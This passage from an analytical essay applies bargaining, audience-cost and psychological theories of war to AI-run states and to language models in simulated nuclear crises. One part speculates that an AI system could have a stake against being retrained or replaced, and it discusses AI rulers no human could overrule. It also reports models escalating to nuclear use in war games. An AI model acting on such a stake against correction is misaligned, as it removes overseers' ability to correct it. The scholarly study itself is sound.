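Negotiators have reason to make such claims even when they are false, and the other side often can't check them. Suppose B thinks the legislature's minimum is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, and that a rejected offer would lead to a war worth 0.3 to B. If B offers 0.6, it keeps 0.4 for certain. If it offers 0.4, it is equally likely to keep 0.6 or go to war, for an average of 0.45. B therefore makes the lower offer and risks war, even if the two governments know everything about each other's armies.

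Putnam also distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government could keep its word but decides not to, from involuntary defection, in which it wants to keep its word but can't get the deal through at home. Germany and Japan carried out their parts of the Bonn agreement more than six months before President Carter decided to free oil prices. Carter could have kept the benefits without acting, but he followed through. The other leaders had worried much more about whether he could deliver than about whether he would cheat. This suggests that commitment problems are milder than the bargaining model implies, at least among allies who expect to meet every year.

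Divisions at home sometimes make agreement easier. Suppose 45% of a legislature would accept only treaty X, another 45% would accept only treaty Y, and the remaining 10% would accept either. Both treaties would then pass with 55%, so the negotiator could offer either one. If 90% of the legislature would accept only X, then only X would pass, and the more united state would be harder to make a deal with.

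### How a public threat becomes believable

Domestic politics can also make threats more credible. An audience cost is the penalty a leader suffers at home for making a public threat and then backing down. Suppose a leader threatens war over a border province and the rival ignores the threat. If war is worth −0.1 to the leader and backing down is worth 0, the leader will back down, and a rival who knows this won't take the threat seriously. Now suppose voters would punish the leader for backing down, which lowers its value to −0.2. The leader then prefers to fight, and the rival has reason to believe the threat.

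The penalty also discourages bluffing. Suppose a leader would never fight but would gain 0.3 if the rival gave way. Without a penalty, this leader loses nothing by bluffing. With a penalty of 0.2, bluffing is worthwhile only if the chance that the rival will give way is above 40%. With a penalty of 0.6, the chance has to be above two-thirds. The rival can therefore learn something from a public threat that it might not learn from a private one.

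Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis as a contest in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment, and the penalty for backing down grows as the confrontation continues. In this model, the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down. Military strength that both sides can observe has no direct effect once the crisis has begun, because leaders already considered it when deciding whether to start one.

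Fearon concluded that democracies should be able to signal their intentions more clearly than authoritarian states. But if both leaders have made public threats and each would lose 0.2 by backing down, they may fight a war that both would have avoided by negotiating in private.

### What survey experiments have found

Audience costs are hard to observe in real crises. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (Crisman‐Cox and Gibilisco 2018) explains that researchers long thought large audience costs would leave no punishments to measure, because leaders would foresee them and never back down. A historian who finds few punished leaders therefore can't tell whether voters don't care or leaders avoid backing down because they expect to be punished.

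Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides which leaders back down. Tomz, an American political scientist, published the first direct evidence in 2007. He had Americans read about a crisis in which one country had invaded another. Some read that the president stayed out from the start, while others read that he threatened to use force and then did nothing. In both cases the invader succeeded and no American troops fought, but disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat. This extra disapproval grew with the level of escalation and was especially clear among politically active citizens. Tomz also found preliminary evidence that people cared about their country's or leader's international reputation.

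The comparison doesn't show exactly what people were punishing. The president who made an empty threat broke his word, but he also threatened war, and some people may have objected mainly to that. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, call the punishment for breaking his word the inconsistency cost and the punishment for making the threat the belligerence cost.

Suppose a leader has 60% approval after staying out, 50% after threatening and then fighting, and 40% after threatening and backing down. The usual experiment would measure an audience cost of 20 points. But approval falls by 10 points even when the leader carries out the threat, so that half of the gap can't be a punishment for inconsistency. Kertzer and Brutger concluded that earlier experiments may have overstated how much people care about inconsistency. The distinction matters because voters' dislike of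 broken threats gives a leader more reason to keep a threat, whereas dislike of threats in general is a reason not to make one.

Whether a threat is believable also depends on how backing down compares with fighting, not just with staying out. Trager (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, made this comparison and found that backing down can hurt a president's approval much more than war does. In some circumstances, a president who cared about approval would certainly prefer a war he would not win to backing down. If this is right, public threats can be extremely credible, but voters can also push a leader into a pointless war.

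In an experiment during the 2016 presidential transition, Evers, Fisher and Schaaf found that Donald Trump's fellow Republicans imposed the same audience costs on him as Democrats did.

There are also doubts about the method. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) argues that people dislike inconsistent politicians in any field. They might disapprove of a president who failed to carry out a threat for the same reason they would disapprove of one who broke a promise about taxes, without thinking about the country's reputation abroad. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) also questions whether the earlier scenarios support the reputation theory, and considers incompetence as another possible complaint. The penalty hurts the leader whatever its cause, but knowing the cause helps predict when it will apply, since voters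 who only dislike incompetence may forgive a retreat that turns out well.

A survey also shows only what people think after reading a few sentences about an imaginary crisis. Real voters hear the president's excuses, and by the next election they may care more about prices.

### Autocrats with audiences

Fearon's examples of audiences include kings, rival ministers and politburos, so his theory never required elections. Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, argues that most autocrats depend on a small group of powerful supporters who can punish them much as voters punish a president. Three conditions have to hold. The supporters must be able and willing to act together against the leader. They must think that backing down after a threat is worse than never having made it. And foreign governments must be able to see that the leader is at risk.

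Officials find it difficult to act together against a leader because a plotter who moves alone may end up in prison. How difficult it is depends largely on who controls the secret police. Stalin controlled his and could kill officials at will. Nikita Khrushchev didn't control the KGB as fully, and in 1964 his colleagues removed him after securing its support. Nearly all the top officials kept their jobs, so they had little to lose by his fall. Emperor Haile Selassie of Ethiopia, in contrast, promoted ministers from obscurity, and they could expect to fall with him.

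Weeks tested the argument on records of military disputes between states and found that democracies had no significant advantage in signalling over most kinds of autocracy. The exceptions were regimes dominated by one person, some monarchies, and new or unstable regimes whose politics outsiders could not read. Earlier studies had found a democratic advantage because they put all autocracies in one category. Crisman‐Cox and Gibilisco similarly object to using general democracy scores to measure audience costs, and their own estimates account for a free press, the rules for removing leaders and rivalry between states.

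### Doubts from history

Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard (2011) found hardly any sign of audience costs in crises since 1945. Leaders generally avoided threats that would clearly commit them. Voters cared more about whether a policy was good than whether it matched what the leader had said, and they cared about national honour whether or not anyone had made a threat. Authoritarian governments threatened by democracies did not reason about those threats as the theory predicts. In the few cases where audience costs played some role, the public was already hawkish. Marc Trachtenberg (2012), a historian of the Cold War, examined about a dozen great-power crises and did not find audience costs crucial in any of them.

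Barack Obama's later handling of Syria fits their doubts. In 2012 he said that the use of chemical weapons there would cross a red line and change his calculus, but he did not promise to attack. When the Syrian government used them on a large scale the next year, he prepared a strike, then asked Congress to approve it, and then accepted a deal to remove the weapons. Critics have faulted him ever since, but most Americans had opposed the strike, and he might well have lost more support by carrying it out.

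Defenders of the theory can reply that leaders avoid clear threats because they fear the penalty. This would explain why historians find so few punished leaders, and it is consistent with the experiments. But defenders who make this reply concede much of the critics' case, because if leaders rarely make the threats that audience costs would make believable, those costs may be real and still explain little about how states convince each other.

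### Who could punish an AI decision-maker

No AI-run state exists, so applying theories about human governments to one requires inference. Much would depend on whether people could still overrule the AI systems. If voters could remove a human president who could override the systems, the president might still face an audience cost. But the president could also blame the systems for the threat, the retreat or both, and it is unclear whether voters would accept the excuse.

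If no human could overrule the systems, a penalty would have to affect the systems themselves. An AI system has no salary or place in history to lose, but its operators might be able to retrain or replace it. Because retraining could change its goals, it might have more to lose than a president facing retirement. The ability to retrain or replace a system would meet only part of Weeks's first condition. The operators would also have to agree to act, disapprove of retreats and make their intentions visible abroad. They might instead retrain a system for being too aggressive, which would make its threats less believable.

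An AI ruler that nobody could remove would resemble a personal dictator. It might monitor every official, human or artificial, more thoroughly than Stalin's police did. Subordinate systems that it had chosen and could delete would depend on it as Haile Selassie's ministers depended on him. A state run by several independent AI systems, each with its own computers and share of the army, would be closer to a politburo, and the systems could punish one of their own for a failed bluff.

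But losing audience costs might not make much difference. If Snyder and Borghard are right, human states seldom rely on them. An AI-run state could also care about its reputation abroad. If backing down once would lead other states to ignore its next ten threats, it might lose more than 0.2 in future bargains. It would then prefer a war worth −0.1 to backing down, as a president facing angry voters would. But its reputation would matter in this way only if rivals expected the same system, or one with the same aims, to be in charge when those bargains came.

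### Threats that carry themselves out

An AI-run state might replace the domestic penalty for backing down with automatic execution. It could publish a program that attacks if a rival crosses a certain line and that nobody can stop. The state then couldn't back down, however much it would gain by doing so. Promises could work the same way, as in program equilibrium, where each side reads the other's code before acting.

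This works only if the rival knows about the program. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system, known in the West as Dead Hand, that could have helped to order a nuclear strike after an attack killed the country's leaders. The Soviet government kept it secret, so it could not deter an American government that hadn't heard of it.

Rivals would also have to believe that the published program controlled the weapons and that nobody could replace it. Once a threat has failed, the state in the example would gain 0.1 by switching off the program and accepting the loss. It might therefore keep a secret way to do so, and a rival who suspected this would discount the threat. Publishing the code still leaves a need for trust, because someone has to verify the machines that run it.

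If automatic execution did work, it would be more dangerous than an audience cost, because a leader who faces an audience cost can still choose to back down. Suppose new information shows that the war would be worth −0.5 instead of −0.1. A president who would lose 0.2 by backing down would now prefer to back down, but the program would attack anyway.

A program can also mistake an accident for an attack. If it has a 1% chance of a serious false alarm each year, there is about a 26% chance of at least one in 30 years. Goldstein also worries that AI systems could force humans to decide much faster, and people make more errors under time pressure. A delay between the alarm and the response would give people or other systems time to notice a mistake. It would also give the rival time to strike first, or reason to hope that somebody will back down.

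Too much publicity can also get in the way of peace. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2025), in *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, model two groups that would rather live in peace but fear attack. Each group gets 1 if both hold back and 0 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets g, which is less than 1, and the other loses ℓ. A group should hold back only if it thinks the chance that the other will do the same is at least

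$$\frac{\ell}{1+\ell-g}$$

If ℓ is 1 and g is 0.5, this chance is two-thirds. In their model, a group can give something up to send a private reassurance, which makes conflicts start less often but doesn't shorten them once they begin. If such messages sometimes leak, a known success can lead to lasting peace, while a known failure makes later members of both groups more suspicious and can keep them in conflict.

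They therefore recommend private channels unless the public is likely to rally around a success. The model concerns human groups, but the same trade-off could arise for an AI-run state. If such a state made all its decisions open to inspection so that others would trust its promises, it might no longer be able to explore a compromise quietly.

### Bargaining without a parliament

An AI-run state with no legislature to satisfy has a wide win-set only if the system in charge is willing to accept many deals. If the system insists on at least 0.75 and the other side will concede no more than 0.7, they cannot reach a deal, however few people the system has to consult.

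But suppose the system would accept anything better than a war worth 0.5 to it. If B would concede up to 0.7 and the two sides settle halfway, the AI-run state gets 0.6. A similar state with a legislature that insisted on at least 0.6 would get 0.65. Putnam makes the same point about entrenched dictators, who find it harder than democrats to claim that people at home would never accept a bad deal. An AI-run state might therefore reach agreements more easily but on worse terms.

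It could try to make up for this by writing a program that rejects any offer below 0.65, but the rival would reasonably ask why the state couldn't rewrite the program after the rejection. A legislature is more convincing because the negotiator doesn't control it. An AI-run state might therefore bargain better if it left a real veto to a human parliament, or to an AI system with different aims, though it would then risk involuntary defection as other states do.

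An AI-run state might still depend on people who never vote on its treaties. Dockworkers can refuse to unload ships, soldiers to enforce a new border, and engineers to repair the power stations. On Putnam's broad definition of ratification, all of them have a say, but only while the state needs them.

### Citizens whom the state no longer needs

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states serve their citizens partly because they depend on them to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. A ruler who neglects citizens too badly risks strikes, desertion or revolt. If AI systems did most of this work, and taxes on AI companies paid for it, the government would have less reason to listen to its citizens. This could happen without any AI system seizing power. Elections might continue while governments came under less pressure to respect the results.

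States funded by oil offer a partial comparison. Several Gulf monarchies tax their citizens lightly and give them little say in government. But Norway is also rich in oil and remains a democracy, probably in part because its democratic institutions were strong before the oil arrived. So income that doesn't depend on citizens need not end their influence. Norway still needs its citizens to work as police officers, soldiers and civil servants, though, and a fully automated state might not.

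Citizens would also lose some of their influence over war. Suppose a state has a 0.6 chance of winning a war and loses 0.1 by fighting, so it demands at least 0.5. If machines replace most of its soldiers and the loss falls to 0.02, it demands at least 0.58, and the bargaining range narrows. Parents who would have protested against the draft have less reason to do so, and refusing to serve no longer stops a war.

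Fewer deaths might also mean less pressure for revenge. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. Donald Trump approved strikes in response and then called them off, saying that killing about 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of a drone. He would have found it much harder to say this about a dead pilot. But the same lack of pressure may tempt governments to send machines where they wouldn't risk a crew, so it is unclear whether automation would lead to fewer crises or more.

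### Would a democracy of AI systems be peaceful?

Goldstein proposes using domestic politics to prevent war between humans and AI systems. He appeals to the democratic peace, the claim that democracies almost never fight one another, which some scholars extend to civil wars. AI systems could become citizens of existing democracies or have a new democratic state of their own.

Whether this would work depends on why democracies stay at peace with each other. Immanuel Kant thought citizens would hesitate to vote for a war because they would have to fight and pay for it. An AI voter with backup copies in several countries might risk much less. Fearon suggested that democracies may find it easier to trust each other because they signal more clearly. But if Weeks is right that most autocracies signal about as well, clear signals can't be the main reason, since autocracies fight each other. A third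 explanation is that democracies share a habit of settling disputes by compromise. AI systems trained on human writing might learn this habit, but giving them a vote wouldn't guarantee it.

The evidence for the democratic peace is disputed. Henry Farber and Joanne Gowa (1995) found no significant effect before 1914, when democracies were few, and suggested that later democracies stayed at peace with one another because they had a common enemy in the Cold War. If so, a democratic AI state would be safe for its neighbours only while it shared important interests with them.

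Elections among AI systems would also need new rules. A system that could make a million copies of itself before polling day could win any election that gave each copy a vote. If the copies shared one vote, somebody would have to decide when a modified copy counted as a different citizen.

Human voters could be a danger too. Goldstein warns that as AI systems replace workers, leaders may find it convenient to blame the AIs for lost jobs and start a war as a diversion. Some scholars similarly explain Argentina's 1982 invasion of the Falkland Islands as an attempt by its military rulers to distract people from troubles at home. A politician who needed AI citizens' votes would have less to gain from such a campaign. This argument for including AIs in human democracies doesn't depend on the democratic peace.

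## Leaders' psychology and misperception

A leader who wants peace and faces no pressure at home can still misread a rival. In rationalist models, states misjudge each other mainly because of private information. Political psychologists add the errors people make with information they already have. Robert Jervis gave the classic account in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). He had already warned, in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), that states are not individuals and that one can apply psychology to organisations only with great care.

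### Fitting evidence to beliefs

People tend to see what they expect, because they fit new information into the beliefs they already hold. Jervis cites an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed playing cards to people, with some cards in the wrong colour, such as a red spade. People took longer to recognise the odd cards and at first sometimes mistook them for normal ones. Once they had recognised one, they identified others much faster.

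Relying on earlier beliefs isn't necessarily irrational. Suppose one official thinks there is an 80% chance that a neighbour is planning an attack, and another puts it at 20%. The neighbour then holds large manoeuvres, which both officials consider one and a half times as likely if it is planning an attack as if it isn't. If both apply the rules of probability correctly, they will still disagree, because the first official's estimate should rise to 86% and the second's to 27%.

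The error begins when officials read an event as support for a belief only because they already hold that belief. Suppose a third official thinks there is a 50% chance that the neighbour is planning an attack, then sees five events that are equally likely whether or not it is. If a vague suspicion leads her to treat each one as the first two officials treated the manoeuvres, she ends up at 88%, even though the events gave her no evidence either way. Jervis warns that events often give officials' views less independent support than they realise.

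The two cases are hard to tell apart in history. Winston Churchill was right about Hitler and Neville Chamberlain was wrong, but Jervis argues that Churchill was no more open-minded, since both men fitted every German move into what they already thought.

Jervis also holds that leaders overestimate other states' hostility more often than they underestimate it. This is difficult to check, because a government that arms against a peaceful neighbour may never find out that the threat was imaginary. He adds that suspicion can be sensible even when it is probably mistaken. If trusting an aggressor would do ten times as much harm as an unnecessary arms race, a state should arm whenever it sees more than a one in eleven chance of aggression. Historians therefore can't conclude from a government's decision to arm that it thought an attack was likely.

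### Lessons from the last war

When North Korea invaded the South in 1950, President Truman first thought of Japan's invasion of Manchuria. He could as easily have thought of a nineteenth-century European war that didn't matter to the United States. Jervis uses the case to show that leaders often think of an analogy before they analyze the situation. Which analogy comes to mind depends on how recent and important the earlier event was, and on the leader's own part in it. Anthony Eden left the British government in the 1930s because of his views on foreign policy, which turned out to be right. Jervis thinks this probably made Eden quicker to see later opponents, such as Egypt's President Nasser, as new Hitlers.

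Organisations can learn the wrong lesson too. The Cove, an Australian Army website, recounts an example from Jervis's book. After the failed landings at Gallipoli in 1915, the British concluded that attacks from the sea were unlikely to succeed. The Americans, who had not taken part, saw that new technology and doctrine might solve the problem, and they developed the tactics that later worked against Japan.

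Jervis says that Hitler's career does not alter the probability that some other state is an aggressor. One more aggressor in the historical record should in fact raise our estimate a little, but it is a mistake to let one vivid case count for more than dozens of forgotten ones.

A lesson like the one from Gallipoli can outlast the officers who learned it, because staff colleges teach it to their successors. In that respect, a misperception may belong to a state as much as an intention does.

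### Seeing a rival as one person

Officials know how untidy their own government is because they have sat through its meetings and seen orders go astray. But they usually see only a rival's finished policies, so Jervis argues that they tend to see the rival as more centralised, disciplined and coordinated than it is. They look for a rational plan behind its actions, even though they know that no such plan would explain their own. Similarly, Democrats and Republicans in the House of Representatives each tended to see the other party as more united.

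In the late 1880s, Germany and the United States were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents there kept provoking each other. Each government tended to assume that its own agents were following instructions and that the other side's provocations were official policy. In a more dangerous case, during the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 on 27 October 1962 without authority from Moscow, and several of Kennedy's advisers took it as a deliberate escalation by the Soviet leadership.

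Jervis describes a related habit that makes this worse. We credit our own influence when a rival does what we want, but when it does something we dislike, we attribute it to the rival's motives and overlook the possibility that it is afraid of us.

A policymaker who says "Russia fears encirclement" may therefore be making a predictable mistake. A theorist who models Russia as one actor does so to simplify, but an official who does it without noticing may mistake a local commander's own decision for a message from the Kremlin. This also weakens any argument for state personhood that appeals to diplomats' experience, because diplomats would tend to see unified persons even where governments were badly divided.

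A state can still be an agent when its rivals overestimate how unified it is. The error may even make states more unified, since a government that expects to be blamed for everything its officers do has a reason to control them more tightly.

### Losses and gambles

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1979) asked people to choose between losing 3,000 for certain and taking a gamble with an 80% chance of losing 4,000 and a 20% chance of losing nothing. The gamble has a larger average loss, 3,200, but 92% preferred it. When the same amounts were gains, 80% chose the certain 3,000 over the gamble.

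In Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further unit of loss hurts less than the one before. They also give a likely outcome too little weight compared with a certain one. Someone who is already losing may therefore take a bad gamble that offers a chance of getting everything back.

A compromise can look like a loss to leaders on both sides of a territorial dispute. If one state captured a province from another ten years ago, its leaders may already count the province as their own, while the leaders of the state that lost it still count it as stolen. Both sides may then prefer to gamble on war rather than split the province.

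Historians can rarely observe a leader's reference point directly. If they infer it from the decision they want to explain, prospect theory can explain any risky choice after the fact, much as an analyst can make almost any choice look rational by adjusting the utilities.

Kahneman and Jonathan Renshon argued in *Why Hawks Win* (2007) that predictable errors of judgment favour hawks, the advisers who recommend force or reject concessions. Overconfidence is one such error. About 80% of people think they drive better than average, and a general who overrates his army in the same way will advise fighting too often.

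### Individual leaders and groups

If leaders' minds matter, changing the leader should change the chance of war. Michael Horowitz, Allan Stam and Cali Ellis collected the life histories of more than 2,000 leaders who held office between 1875 and 2004 for *Why Leaders Fight* (2015). Former rebels and leaders who had served in the military without seeing combat were especially likely to start military disputes.

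However, countries heading for conflict may choose such leaders. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2009) dealt with this problem by comparing assassination attempts that killed a leader with attempts that failed, since luck often decides which attempts succeed. They found that killing an autocrat made a move to democracy more likely, and that assassinations affected small-scale conflicts. Both studies count against Morgenthau's belief that foreign policy stays much the same whoever is in office, though neither shows that most policies change with the leader.

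Leaders also have advisers, who might correct their mistakes. Joshua Kertzer, Marcus Holmes and colleagues tested this in three large online experiments for *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022). They looked at three biases:

- Risk-seeking over losses is the tendency that prospect theory describes.
- Intentionality bias makes people more likely to think an act was deliberate when it does more harm.
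- Reactive devaluation makes a proposal look worse because the other side made it.

The researchers compared individuals with groups. Some groups had a leader, while others decided as equals, and the groups also varied in how diverse their members were. The groups were just as biased as the individuals, and neither way of organising them reduced the bias significantly. Diverse groups did no better than groups with similar members and were slightly more likely to disagree. Kertzer told the Harvard Gazette (2022) that groups may sometimes take even more risks than individuals when they are losing. He doubted that a committee would have restrained Vladimir Putin from riskier action after the invasion of Ukraine went worse than Putin had expected.

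Cabinet members, unlike a group of strangers online, know the subject and have careers to protect. In *No Substitute for Experience* (2017), Elizabeth Saunders studies how the balance of experience between a leader and the advisers affects decisions in war. The two American wars against Iraq suggest why this balance might matter. Dick Cheney and Colin Powell held senior posts under both presidents Bush, but the father knew far more about foreign policy than the son and so was better placed to question them.

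Critics of psychological theories often say that we can infer little about a state from a bias in individuals, because groups might cancel it out. If groups keep the bias, as the experiments suggest, a state may be more like a person than these critics think, though less like a rational actor.

### Mearsheimer and Rosato's defence

John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato defend the rationality of states in *How States Think* (2023). They count a policy as rational if it rests on a credible theory of world politics and results from deliberation. A theory is credible if its assumptions are realistic, its logic is consistent and some evidence supports it. Deliberation means that policymakers debate the options openly before someone with authority decides. A rational policy can still fail. It also does not have to maximise expected utility, since Mearsheimer and Rosato think leaders rarely have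 the information to assign meaningful probabilities.

Mearsheimer and Rosato examine ten decisions that other scholars have often called irrational and argue that all ten were rational. Five concern grand strategy, such as the American decision to expand NATO after the Cold War. The other five concern crises, including Germany's decision for war in 1914, Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor and Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941. They classify four further cases as not rational, including the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961 and the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Because they chose the fourteen cases themselves, the proportion they judge rational cannot be used to estimate how often states are rational.

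Critics object that the book defends the claim that states are rational by redefining rationality. A leader could reach a credible theory through a bad analogy, ignore the evidence against it for years and still count as rational, as long as colleagues had a proper debate. The definition also depends heavily on scholars' judgement of which theories are credible.

Mearsheimer and Rosato can fairly answer that expected-utility theory requires calculations that no government makes. But their definition of rationality can't support models that assume such calculations. In Fearon's account, fully rational states with the same information agree on the odds of winning. Two governments that are rational in Mearsheimer and Rosato's sense could share all their information, rely on different credible theories and each expect to win. War could then break out without private information or a commitment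 problem.

### How much bias the model can absorb

In the bargaining model, some bias still leaves room for a settlement. In the earlier case, A has a 0.6 chance of winning, war costs each side 0.1 and the bargaining range runs from 0.5 to 0.7. Overconfidence narrows this range, but closes it only if each side overestimates its own chance of winning by at least 0.1.

Prospect theory's view of losses has a similar effect. Suppose each side regards the whole territory as its own, so that every concession is a loss, and a loss of size y feels as bad as yᵇ. A smaller b means that further losses hurt less and less. If the costs of war stay the same, A accepts a share x and B concedes it when

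$$(1-x)^b < 0.4 + 0.1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad x^b < 0.6 + 0.1$$

With b = 1, this gives the original range. Tversky and Kahneman later estimated b at 0.88 for individuals, which narrows the range to about 0.55 to 0.67. If b is below about 0.73, no settlement satisfies both sides.

So the unitary model can accommodate biases that are small compared with the costs of war, and more of them when war would be more destructive. It can also include a stable bias as a characteristic of the state, as it does here with b. Biases that point the same way are more of a problem. Overconfidence and risk-seeking both narrow the bargaining range, and together they may eliminate it when neither would alone.

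The model works worst when choices depend on how the options are described. If officials would fight to "avoid losing" half a province but would accept the same half as a "gain", the state has no single ranking of outcomes to put into the model. To predict its choice, we would have to look inside the state and find out which description its officials had in mind.

### Language models in simulated crises

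An AI system isn't necessarily closer to the rational actor than a president is, even though it has no humiliation at Munich to avenge and no career to protect. Larger language models rank outcomes quite consistently when they choose between pairs, but handling a crisis takes more than ranking outcomes. They also learn from human writing, which is full of bad analogies and wishful thinking.

In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had copies of a language model run eight imaginary countries. The results were discouraging. All five models they tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. These models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

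Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran longer simulations for *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself. Every turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. Each then announced what it intended to do, called its signal, and chose its actual action, which could be different. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored these on a scale up to 1,000, which the models were not shown.

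Actions matched signals about 70% of the time overall, but only half the time for Gemini. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but at middle levels its actions went further than its signals in 70% of cases. Such gaps are compatible with rationality, since a rational state may also bluff or conceal its plans.

It is harder to explain why, in about 650 decisions, no model chose any of the eight options that were concessions, even when it was losing badly. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme, which a random accident built into the simulation escalated.

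Payne also looked for misperception. GPT-5.2's forecasts overestimated its opponents' restraint by an average of 43 points on the scale. Gemini's underestimated it by 55 points, the error that Jervis thought more common in statesmen. Claude's errors nearly cancelled out, but in games without a deadline its forecasts were still off by an average of 85 points.

GPT-5.2 played very differently in games with deadlines. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. If those six wins had been spread at random over the twelve games, the chance of all six falling in deadline games would have been about 3%. But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the stakes changed too, as Payne acknowledges. And a readiness to gamble just before certain defeat fits prospect theory and rational choice equally well, because a player that will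 lose anyway has little reason to be careful. To distinguish between the two theories, researchers would have to describe the same outcomes to a model once as gains and once as losses.

### War rates in a simpler game

Maxim Chupilkin used a much simpler game in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026). In each period, copies of the same model choose to attack or do nothing, and the game ends as soon as anyone attacks. The best outcome for an agent is to attack while the other does nothing, followed by peace, then mutual attack, then being attacked while doing nothing. Chupilkin changed one feature at a time, by adding a third agent, revealing that the game would last exactly ten periods, or letting the agents send public messages. He ran 20 games for each combination of model and treatment, or 320 in all. His results imply these shares of games that ended in war:

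| | Basic game | Three agents | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81% | 100% | 43% |

Chupilkin concludes that the models respond to strategic incentives much as international relations theory predicts. The totals support this conclusion better than the details do.

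Adding a third agent makes war more likely partly because one more agent could attack. If each copy of GPT-5 Mini attacked half the time, two copies would fight in 75% of games and three in 87.5%, even if their behaviour didn't change. The observed figure was 95%. Sonnet's rise from no wars to 30% is better evidence that a third agent changes behaviour.

Agents could read each other's messages only from the second period onwards, yet almost all the wars began in the first. There were 51 first-period wars in the basic game and 33 in the game with messages, which accounts for the whole difference between the two treatments. Apparently, just being told that they could communicate made the agents more peaceful.

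When the game had a known end, the models often recited a textbook argument that both sides will attack in the last period, so neither has a reason to hold back in the one before, and so on back to the start. But in this game an attack also ends all future payoffs. If the four outcomes pay 4, 3, 2 and 1 per period and the payoffs add up, two agents who keep the peace for nine periods and fight in the tenth get 9 × 3 + 2 = 29 each, whereas attacking a peaceful opponent at once brings only 4. Neither gains by attacking early, so the textbook argument fails with these payoffs. It works with others, for example if the loss from mutual attack is larger than the gain from a period of peace. The prompt only ranked the outcomes, so it didn't settle which strategy was rational. The models attacked in all 80 games, and in 60 of them at least one attacked immediately. They may have recognised a familiar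 puzzle and given its usual answer, much as a statesman might misuse the Munich analogy.

### From simulations to command

The two experiments differ on which models are aggressive. Claude Sonnet 4 escalated relentlessly in Payne's crises, while Sonnet was by far the most peaceful model in Chupilkin's game. GPT-5 attacked in nearly all of Chupilkin's games, but GPT-5.2 was so passive in Payne's open-ended games that its opponents exploited it. The versions may differ, and Chupilkin identifies two of his models only as Sonnet and Gemini. Still, the reversal suggests that a model's apparent character depends heavily on the task, which makes it harder to attribute one stable set of preferences to the model.

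Researchers can also mistake a character created by their prompts for the model's own. Payne calls Gemini "The Madman" because it described unpredictability as a tool. But his instructions portrayed the leader of one of the two states as unpredictable, and Gemini was playing that leader in several of the passages he quotes. In another scenario, he told the models that the opportunity might not come again, and they gave this as a reason to act.

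The samples are also small. Payne's comparison of how models behave against copies of themselves is based on one game per model. All the developers have since released newer models, so even a reliable result might not apply to the systems a government would use now.

Above all, nobody dies in a simulation, so a model that recognises a game may treat nuclear weapons as game pieces. Its behaviour in a game, whether aggressive or restrained, is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave in command. Payne says that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. Models are more likely to advise officials, who could ignore the advice, or trust it too much because it sounds impartial. To learn how AI changes a state's decisions, researchers therefore need to test officials and models together. In Payne's summary, an earlier experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found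 language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China, but it tested the two groups separately.

People dealing with an AI-run state might make Jervis's error in an extreme form. If they knew one system was in charge, they would have even more reason to see a plan behind everything the state did. But accidents would still happen. In Payne's simulation, accidents were unlikely on any given turn, and only the side that had one knew about it. An opponent who took every move as deliberate would usually have been right, but would have misread at least one escalation in most games, because 18 of the 21 games included at least one accident.
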